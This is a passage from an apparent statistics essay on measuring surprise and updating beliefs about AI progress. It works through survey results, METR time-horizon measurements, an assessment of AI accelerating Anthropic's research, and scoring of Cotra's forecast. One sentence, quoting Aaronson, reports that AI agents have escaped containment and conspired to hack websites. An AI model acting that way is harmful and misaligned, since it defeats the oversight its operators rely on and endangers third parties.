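Adding a hypothesis called "something else" is a poor substitute for the search, because it is hard to say how probable the result would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the forecaster with three rates of progress had also given "something else" a 2% chance. Its probability would rise to 67% if it made the result 1% likely, but only to 17% if it made the result 0.1% likely. The forecaster has no good way to choose between 1% and 0.1% without saying what the something else is.

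The comparison should use the forecast recorded before the release. Refitting the trend to include the new result before checking whether it fits uses the result twice, which can make it look less surprising. Bayarri and colleagues demonstrate this with ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, after changing the largest to 8. When they fitted the model to all ten numbers, the outlier's p-value was 0.10, which few people would worry about. When they left the outlier out of the fit, its p-value was 0.00006.

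### A wrong prior or a wrong model

Bayarri and Castellanos point out that when the prior contains real information, a surprising result from a prior predictive check doesn't show whether the prior or the model is bad. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, propose testing for the two failures separately. The model fails if the data are surprising under every hypothesis in it. If some hypothesis fits the data well but had very little prior probability, they call the problem prior-data conflict.

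More data eventually corrects a wrong prior, because the prior has less influence as results accumulate. A forecaster who began with the wrong beliefs about the pace of progress will eventually recover. But if the model leaves out the true hypothesis, the forecaster will become confident in whichever wrong one fits the data best. Evans and Moshonov therefore check the model first, and look for a conflict with the prior only if the model passes.

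The test of the prior uses only the part of the data that bears on the hypotheses. In one example, the unknown quantity is a success rate, the prior puts most of its weight well below 50%, and there are ten attempts. Only the number of successes matters for testing this prior. Nine successes give a p-value of about 0.0001, a clear conflict with the prior, while one success gives 0.74. The order of the successes doesn't bear on the prior, but it can be evidence against the model. If all the failures came before all the successes, the success rate probably wasn't constant.

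A similar split works for two benchmarks that should reflect the same trend. Suppose the forecaster's belief about the trend has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each benchmark adds independent noise of 0.5.

| Results | Z-score of their average | Z-score of their difference | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 | The prior |
| 3.0 and −2.8 | 0.1 | 8.2 | The model or a measurement |

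A single result leaves no difference to examine. Some value of the trend always fits one number perfectly, so this model can't fail the test, and any warning looks like a conflict with the prior. One surprising score therefore can't show whether a forecaster had the wrong expectations or the wrong model of how scores arise.

Some Bayesians see no need for such a test, because an honest prior is what the person believed, and a conflict with the data wouldn't oblige them to abandon it. Evans and Moshonov reply that knowing about the conflict is still useful, especially when other people will rely on the analysis. Most published AI forecasts are analyses of this kind.

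Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020) use Bayesian surprise itself to test whether a result conflicts with the forecaster's prior beliefs, in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*. They calculate how much the result changed those beliefs, then how likely a change at least that large was under the original beliefs. In the opening section's table, a score of 83% gave the first forecaster 0.79 bits of Bayesian surprise. The chance of a change at least that large was 15%, which is too high to cast doubt on the forecaster's model.

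In the normal model, Bayesian surprise always grows with the size of the miss, so this test's p-value equals the two-sided tail probability of the z-score. A result three standard deviations out has the same p-value whatever the gain, although a higher gain makes the Bayesian surprise much larger. Nott and colleagues prefer to treat the p-value as context for the divergence, and stress that it doesn't measure evidence.

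The test from Nott and colleagues can't detect a missing hypothesis. The result with a probability of 0.01% under all three rates of progress changes no beliefs, so it passes the test easily. Nott and colleagues say that the model has to be checked first, because no prior can fix a model in which no hypothesis fits the data.

### Breaks in the trend

Sometimes a forecaster can name the missing possibility: the old trend may have ended. Bayes-factor surprise, which Liakoni and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures the evidence for this. Modirshanechi and colleagues define it as the probability of the result if the forecaster's beliefs were reset to what they were before any data came in, divided by its probability under current beliefs:

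S = p(x | reset beliefs) / p(x | current beliefs)

If q is the prior chance of a break, the reset beliefs should receive a weight of

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = q / (1 − q)

The new belief is a mixture of two updates by Bayes' rule, one from the reset beliefs, with weight γ, and one from the current beliefs, with weight 1 − γ. If the chance of a break is 5%, γ is 5% when the ratio is 1, 21% when it is 5, 51% when it is 20, and 84% when it is 100.

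Suppose that after years of data, a forecaster expects time horizons to grow by 2 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Before seeing any data, the forecaster had the same central estimate but a standard deviation of 1.5. The forecaster sees a 5% chance of a break in the trend, which would reset their beliefs to those earlier ones. This year's measured growth is 3.2 doublings, with noise of 0.3. If a break were impossible, the estimate would rise only to 2.4. But the figure is 44 times as probable under the reset beliefs, which raises the probability of a break to 70% and the estimate to 2.9. If measured growth had been 2.5 instead, the probability of a break would have fallen to 3%. So the forecaster responds weakly to small misses and strongly to large ones, the reverse of what happens when readings may be faulty.

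The base-2 logarithm of the Bayes-factor surprise, S, is the weight of evidence for a break in bits, so a ratio of 20 is 4.3 bits. Because S is a ratio, it can be low even when surprisal is high, if the result was about equally improbable under the current and the reset beliefs.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also cite experiments in which people ignored the chance of a break when they predicted, but allowed for it when they updated afterwards. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend may do the same. If a result has a probability of 1% under the trend and 20% after a break, its surprisal is 6.6 bits under a forecast that ignores the chance of a break. Including a 5% chance of a break raises the probability to 1.95% and lowers the surprisal to 5.7 bits.

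The weight on a break also depends on how vague the reset beliefs are. If the forecaster's original standard deviation had been 15 doublings a year instead of 1.5, growth of 3.2 would have been only 6 times as probable after a reset as without one, and the weight on a break would have been 24% instead of 70%. Very vague beliefs spread probability over so many absurd growth rates that little is left for any plausible one. A forecaster who wants to notice a break therefore needs a reasonably definite idea of what growth might look like after it.

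## From a benchmark result to beliefs about timelines and risk

Most people who follow benchmark scores care about broader questions, such as when AI will automate research or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A score usually affects beliefs about these questions only by changing beliefs about the pace of progress, and the update shrinks at each step.

Suppose someone gives fast progress a 50% probability, and a high score raises it to 90%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits. The same person thinks AI has a 40% chance of automating AI research by 2030 if progress is fast, and a 25% chance if it is slow. Before the score, the overall probability of automation by 2030 was

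0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 25% = 32.5%

and after it the probability is

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 25% = 38.5%

The 40-point change in beliefs about progress leads to a 6-point change in beliefs about automation. The Bayesian surprise for automation is 0.01 bits, about a fiftieth of the figure for progress.

### The data-processing inequality

If a result bears on a question only through progress, the KL divergence for the question can't exceed the KL divergence for progress. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. To see why it holds, consider the person's joint beliefs about progress and the question. The KL divergence between the new and old joint beliefs splits up in two ways:

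D(joint) = D(progress) + average D(question, given progress)

D(joint) = D(question) + average D(progress, given question)

The score doesn't change the 40% and the 25%, so the last term in the top line is zero and D(joint) equals D(progress). D(question) is therefore D(progress) minus an average of divergences. Divergences are never negative, so D(question) can't be larger than D(progress). In the example, D(progress) is 0.53 bits, of which 0.01 bits is about automation. The other 0.52 bits is what someone who already knew whether automation was coming by 2030 would still learn about progress from the score, on average.

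How much is lost depends on how strongly the question is tied to progress. Throughout the table, belief about progress rises from 50% to 90%, while the strength of the tie varies.

| Automation by 2030 if fast | Automation by 2030 if slow | Probability before | Probability after | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 32.5% | 38.5% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 15% | 37.5% | 55.5% | 0.10 |
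| 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |

Better evidence about progress doesn't change the probability of automation much when the two are only weakly linked. With the figures in the top row, even proof of fast progress would raise the probability of automation by 2030 only to 40%. The score was nine times as probable under fast progress as under slow, but only 1.3 times as probable if automation comes by 2030 as if it doesn't. For any result that bears on automation only through progress, that second ratio can't exceed about 1.4.

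A benchmark score often affects beliefs about risk indirectly, through beliefs about timelines. If the person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance with automation by 2030 and a 5% chance without it, the score raises the probability of a catastrophe from 6.6% to 6.9%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.0001 bits. A change this small can still affect a decision, as in the earlier example of the $5 million precaution.

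The inequality also holds for the reverse divergence, total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But it fails if the result changes how the person thinks progress and the question are related. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, provides an example. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An AI counts as an automated coder when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.)

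Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, which is an update about progress. Kokotajlo had also lowered the estimated 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This second change is an update about how time horizons relate to automation, like changing the 40% and 25% in the example, and the inequality does not limit its size.

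In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the second, which is much more directly related to that question than a test score is.

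### Two views of the future, similar scores

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI found that this half predicted the year's results about as well as the rest. Respondents with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

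One explanation is that people who expect the same benchmark results can disagree about what those results mean. Someone may expect human-level machines to take decades because they think progress on tests will slow down, or because they think high scores won't translate into useful work. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who had short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who had publicly argued for timelines of several decades. If both give a benchmark score the same probability, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so the score gives an observer no reason to move towards either view.

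However, two groups can be equally accurate over a whole survey even if some of the likelihood ratios differ from 1. Epoch AI also found that respondents with shorter timelines tended to make higher benchmark forecasts. Suppose that, compared with the other respondents, this group gave twice the probability to the Cybench result, which was above its median forecast, and half the probability to the SWE-bench Verified result, which was below its median forecast. Each result would be evidence on its own, but the likelihood ratios of 2 and ½ multiply to 1, so the two together would leave an observer's beliefs unchanged.

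We also can't use the survey to compare the full range of opinion, because 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040. It may be easier to tell these people apart from someone who expects such machines in 2100 than from one another.

Evidence about usefulness might distinguish the two views better. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models were becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted. Revenue is a partial counterexample because it grew faster than either group expected.

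Some of the survey's questions were more directly about risk. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from "medium" to "high". Epoch AI counts this as having happened, which gives it a surprisal of 1.7 bits. Many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but a model could also reach "high" by helping people with only basic training to create a known type of threat, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. This result bears directly on the risk of misuse, which doesn't have to be inferred from the general pace of progress. However, it depends on a company's own rating system. OpenAI replaced that system in April 2025, so AI Digest had expected in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* that the question would have no answer.

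### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, so AI Digest could compare forecasts from before and after the announcement. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. This was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from before the announcement. Forecasts made afterward were generally higher for RE-Bench and much higher for FrontierMath.

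Part of that rise was automatic. The question was about the best score by the end of 2025, so anyone who accepted the o3 result had to predict at least 24%, even if they expected no further progress. A forecast of the additional gain after o3 would have better measured whether beliefs about the pace of progress had changed.

The people who answered before and after were also different. AI Digest recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and its own contacts, and several well-known researchers shared their forecasts, which may have attracted followers with similar views. The difference between the two groups therefore combines changes of mind with differences in who answered and in the starting scores they saw, some of which changed during the survey. Asking the same people twice would have removed the differences in who answered.

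The comparison covers RE-Bench and FrontierMath but not the respondents' timelines. A forecaster could have doubled their FrontierMath prediction without changing their predicted date for human-level machines.

### GPT-5 and the jump that didn't come

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's updated probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development. The probability that it would happen by the start of 2029 had fallen from 25% in January to about 15%, and the probability for the start of 2033 had fallen from 50% to 45%.

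| Full automation of AI research | January 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% |

The Bayesian surprise over these three periods is 0.04 bits. The fall from 25% to 15% implies that Greenblatt thought the year's evidence was about half as likely if automation comes before 2029 as if it comes later.

METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 and the longer-term 210. But Greenblatt had thought even faster progress was plausible, perhaps enough for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. No such large jump had come. By conservation of expected evidence, if a jump would have made early automation more likely, the absence of one had to make early automation less likely. For example, if Greenblatt had given a jump a 20% chance, a jump would have had to raise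 the probability of automation before 2029 to 65%.

The same evidence had mixed implications for automation by 2033. Steady growth made Greenblatt more confident that the trend would continue, which by itself would make automation by then more likely. Greenblatt thought the absence of a jump slightly outweighed this.

A commenter on Redwood Research's post asked whether this was too large a reaction to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Greenblatt replied that most of the update didn't come from GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write the update up. The change therefore reflects about seven months of evidence, and GPT-5's own effect must have been smaller or partly offset by other results.

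Greenblatt's reasoning also shows how an update about time horizons can lead to a smaller update about timelines. Automation before 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Greenblatt gave this about a 25% chance. AI would then still have to automate research engineering, which would probably take substantially more than a year, and then the rest of AI research, which might take another 3 to 18 months. A new time horizon measurement is evidence about the month-long tasks, but is only weak evidence of how long the later stages will take.

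Progress can also look very different on tasks with easily checked results. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the 50% time horizon for some such software tasks was between a month and several years as of March 2026. At 90% reliability, the horizon was much shorter.

### Bond yields

Investors rarely publish probabilities for transformative AI, but their beliefs may affect bond prices. People who expect to be much richer or dead in the future have less reason to save, so they would demand a higher return on long-term bonds. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such effects around the dates of 30 major model releases from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025.

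*What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around AI releases in 2023 and 2024, typically by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points), and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. This distinction matters because prices should already reflect a release that only met expectations. The pattern also suggests that investors were reacting to something about AI rather than to the dates themselves.

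It is much less clear which belief changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple economic model in which lower yields mean investors expect slower consumption growth. That is an odd reaction to good news about AI, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall in yields a puzzle. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that lower growth expectations may not fully explain it. Greater uncertainty could also contribute, because people who are less sure of their future income tend to save more, which pushes yields down.

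We therefore can't tell from the direction of the movement whether investors became more hopeful or more worried. Thirty releases are also a small sample, and many other kinds of economic news move bond yields over several weeks. The result passes several statistical tests designed for small samples, so it is reasonable evidence that releases affect long-term yields. But it doesn't include the prior and posterior needed to calculate Bayesian surprise.

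### Looking inside Anthropic

In November 2026, several forecasters changed their forecasts much more than Greenblatt had in 2025. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

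METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Evidence like this can produce a large update because it bears directly on automation rather than working through a general belief about progress. If AI is already doing much of the work of AI research, full automation is closer. The person who gave automation by 2030 a 32.5% chance might think METR's findings are five times as probable if automation comes by then as if it doesn't. Their probability would then rise to 71%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.44 bits. The earlier benchmark score had a likelihood ratio of nine for fast progress, but the update it produced on automation was only about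 a fortieth as large.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration at least that large by November. Under that forecast, such an outcome has a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits.

Their beliefs about automation also changed substantially. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means an AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. By November, every member of the team thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo's median had become at least a year earlier.

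Lifland and colleagues applied Bayes' rule by simulation, as one of several methods. They ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI accelerated progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026. These estimates rely on the small share of runs that produced something like METR's result, so any error in the model's tails could change them a great deal. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

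### How direct was the look?

Much of the public evidence in METR's assessment is still a benchmark result. The estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect more complex work.

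Most of the more direct evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR considered most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to update on METR's judgement as well as on the published data. The data-processing inequality applies here too, so outsiders can't expect to learn more, on average, from METR's conclusions than they would from the full evidence.

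In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the redacted material. Cotra argues that researchers' work is only one contributor to progress, alongside computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires speeding up the researchers much more, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. The two figures are encouragingly close, but both are rough, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

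A result can also change beliefs about timelines more than beliefs about what happens after automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. For progress to keep accelerating without more computing power, better models have to do more research work, that work has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce better models. METR's findings greatly strengthened Davidson's belief that better models do more research work. They had less effect on Davidson's beliefs about the rest of the loop, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down later. Six days later, Davidson revised the piece to say explicitly that the update towards short timelines took METR's report at face value.

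The risk from existing models is a separate question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Someone could therefore sharply raise their estimate of danger in 2027 without thinking that those models were dangerous.

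Not everyone made a large update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports only minor changes of view, because the findings matched what AI companies had already said. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many people were correcting earlier failures to update. Mowshowitz still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

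### What mathematics says about AI research

Patel, who had earlier contrasted impressive models with useful ones, began to expect faster progress at about the same time. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away earlier in the year. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

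A major reason was AI's rapid advance in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, in 2026. This is much stronger evidence than one benchmark score, but how much it applies to AI research depends on how similar the two fields are. Patel argues that they are similar in the way that matters, because AI companies mostly want methods that work in experiments, and models are already good at persistently trying ideas and combining knowledge from different areas.

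The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research, where recent progress has needed little new theory. If Patel is right, ability in mathematics is closely tied to ability in AI research, and a large update from a solved problem is reasonable. The update should be much smaller if future progress in AI depends on choosing good questions.

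Patel's essay also cites evidence about AI research itself, including METR's assessment and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It's therefore impossible to calculate how much of Patel's change in view came from mathematics alone.

People can make such updates easier to judge by saying in advance how a result would change their beliefs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that many sceptical computer scientists said twenty years earlier that they would worry once AI agents escaped containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. Now that these things have happened, Aaronson objects to people who choose a new warning sign each time. Someone who said that an event would be alarming has implied that it is more probable in a dangerous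 world than in a safe one. They can revise that opinion, but they need a better reason than that the event occurred.

Well-informed people still disagreed after the events of 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move someone from 20% to 50%. But the two also disagreed about how well powerful future AI systems would treat people, and about whether the generally good behaviour of current systems is relevant. Faster research at Anthropic is only weak evidence on either question.

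## One forecast of AI time horizons, scored by every measure

Ajeya Cotra's forecast from the opening section, made on 14 January 2026, was that METR's longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Few forecasters record percentiles, publish a revision and explain it, so this forecast is a good test case for all the measures.

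### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives each AI model 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it about six times on each. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the same work as quickly as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a test of the task.

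METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals ¼. If β is 0.6, that length is about a tenth of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours. To get a 95% interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

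A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### How far off a reading could be

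The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of those. None takes more than about 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes Joel Becker of METR, who thought that adding or removing a single task could change the result for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

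METR's published figure for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep curves, which had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) then tested how much other reasonable choices would matter:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
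|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Using only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the model a better record lowers its score. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The longest tasks on the list are probably there partly because METR overestimated their length, so an adjustment for errors is needed. Barry found that about 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The adjustment is very uncertain. All these figures are inside the published interval, though the last is only just inside.

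The October re-analysis by Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than it seems to. Their more flexible curves improved the estimates mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and barely changed the fit for the strongest models. They also warn that there is no reason to expect the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is to hold for tasks longer than the current ones.

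*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and this widened the intervals by 14%. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

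Cotra's question was about the longest horizon of any model, which also introduces a selection effect. The highest of several noisy measurements is more likely than the others to be too high. If five equally capable models were each measured with as much noise as Opus 4.6, and their errors were independent, the highest measurement would typically be about twice the true horizon. The real effect is smaller because all the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared.

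### A February reading and a December forecast

Cotra's percentiles are nearly symmetric on a log scale, so a log-normal distribution fits them well. Its standard deviation in natural logarithms is

σ = ln(40/15) / 1.68 = 0.58

which is 0.84 doublings. The fitted curve has a 20th percentile of 14.7 hours and an 80th of 39.2, close to the figures that Cotra gave.

Comparing Opus 4.6 directly with this curve would be a mistake. The 12-hour reading has a z-score of −1.2, which looks like a disappointment, yet Cotra responded by raising the forecast. The forecast was for December, and METR published the reading in February. A February reading is evidence about December only if the forecaster has some idea of how horizons grow in between. (It also sets a floor, since the record can't fall unless METR revises it, but only 12% of Cotra's forecast was below 12 hours.)

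The record in January was 4.8 hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. That model came out about 13 months before the end of 2026, and steady growth from 4.8 hours to Cotra's 24 would have reached 6.5 hours when Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months later. The reading was 1.8 times that, or 0.61 higher in natural logarithms. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies noise with a standard deviation of

τ = ln(66/5.3) / 3.92 = 0.64

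so measurement noise alone could easily explain the gap. Barry's alternative figures of 7.2 and 7.6 hours would put the model only slightly above the path that Cotra had predicted.

The reading should have raised the December median from 24 hours to about 26, whether progress is steady or comes in independent jumps. In the steady case, suppose the forecaster takes the 4.8 hours as correct and is unsure only about the growth rate. Most of the uncertainty in the December forecast builds up later in the year, so by February the standard deviation of the true horizon is only 0.11, and the forecaster should attribute nearly all of the gap to noise. If progress comes in independent jumps, a fast start to the year doesn't help predict the rest of it.

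The two assumptions give similar answers only because the reading is so noisy. If METR could measure horizons exactly, the forecaster who assumed independent jumps would move to 44 hours, and the one who assumed steady growth would move to nearly 600 hours. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* showed that METR's existing data aren't enough to tell which growth model is right.

A simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on the starting point and the trend. The next table projects the horizon ten months ahead, using three doubling times that METR calculated from different periods.

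| Doubling time | If the true horizon was 7 hours | If it was 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 21 hours | 35 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 35 hours | 60 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 75 hours | 128 hours |

Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling about every 99 days. This is possible on the fastest of the three trends, but the 12-hour reading alone doesn't justify expecting it.

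Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either, and gave other reasons for the revision. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra also argued that very long projects can usually be divided into shorter ones. If an AI can reliably complete 80-hour tasks and organise its own work, it might make progress on projects of any size, and measured horizons could then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, but the possibility makes it hard to set an upper limit for the forecast.

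### Scoring a reading of 100 hours

Suppose METR had reported 100 hours at the end of December. The score depends on whether Cotra was forecasting the figure METR would publish or the true horizon. If she was forecasting the published figure, the standard deviation of 0.58 already includes measurement noise. If she was forecasting the true horizon, adding measurement noise widens the forecast for the published figure to a standard deviation of √(0.58² + 0.64²) = 0.87.

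| | Forecast of the published figure | Forecast of the true horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 2.45 | 1.64 |
| Chance of 100 hours or more | 0.7% | 5% |
| The same chance in bits (S-value) | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Surprisal of a figure within 10% of 100 hours (bits) | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Expected surprisal for a band of that width (bits) | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The surprisal and the S-value in the first column are both 7.1 by coincidence. They come from different probabilities, and changing the width of the band would change the surprisal but not the S-value.

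The scale and the shape of the curve also affect the scores. On an ordinary scale, a normal distribution with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours would give a z-score of 4.9. If we keep the log scale but use a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of 100 hours or more is 3.3% instead of 0.7%, which lowers the S-value from 7.1 to 4.9 bits. The normal and t curves on the log scale fit Cotra's three percentiles about equally well.

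To calculate an update, we need to know how much of the forecast's spread was noise. If Cotra was forecasting the true horizon, the gain is

K = 0.58² / (0.58² + 0.64²) = 0.45

The median moves 45% of the way from 24 hours to 100 on a log scale, to 46 hours. The standard deviation falls from 0.58 to 0.43. Other measures of the same change are:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight of evidence for a true horizon of 48 hours over 24 | 2.6 bits |
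| Bayesian surprise (KL, posterior to prior) | 1.0 bit |
| KL, prior to posterior | 1.8 bits |
| Total variation | 48 percentage points |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | 0.95 doublings |
| Postdictive surprise, for another equally noisy reading | 0.5 bits |

If we widen the noise by the 14% that ErnestScribbler found, the new median is 42 hours instead of 46, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.7 bits.

If Cotra was forecasting the published figure, there is no such answer, because the forecast doesn't separate noise from the rest of its variance. It can't have included noise of 0.64, because its whole spread was 0.58. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, the record holder when Cotra made the forecast, implied noise of about 0.62, so the forecast was probably a little too narrow for figures as uncertain as METR's. Kwa notes that errors are partly shared between models and so matter less in comparisons between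 them, which makes the mismatch less serious.

### METR's November figure

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

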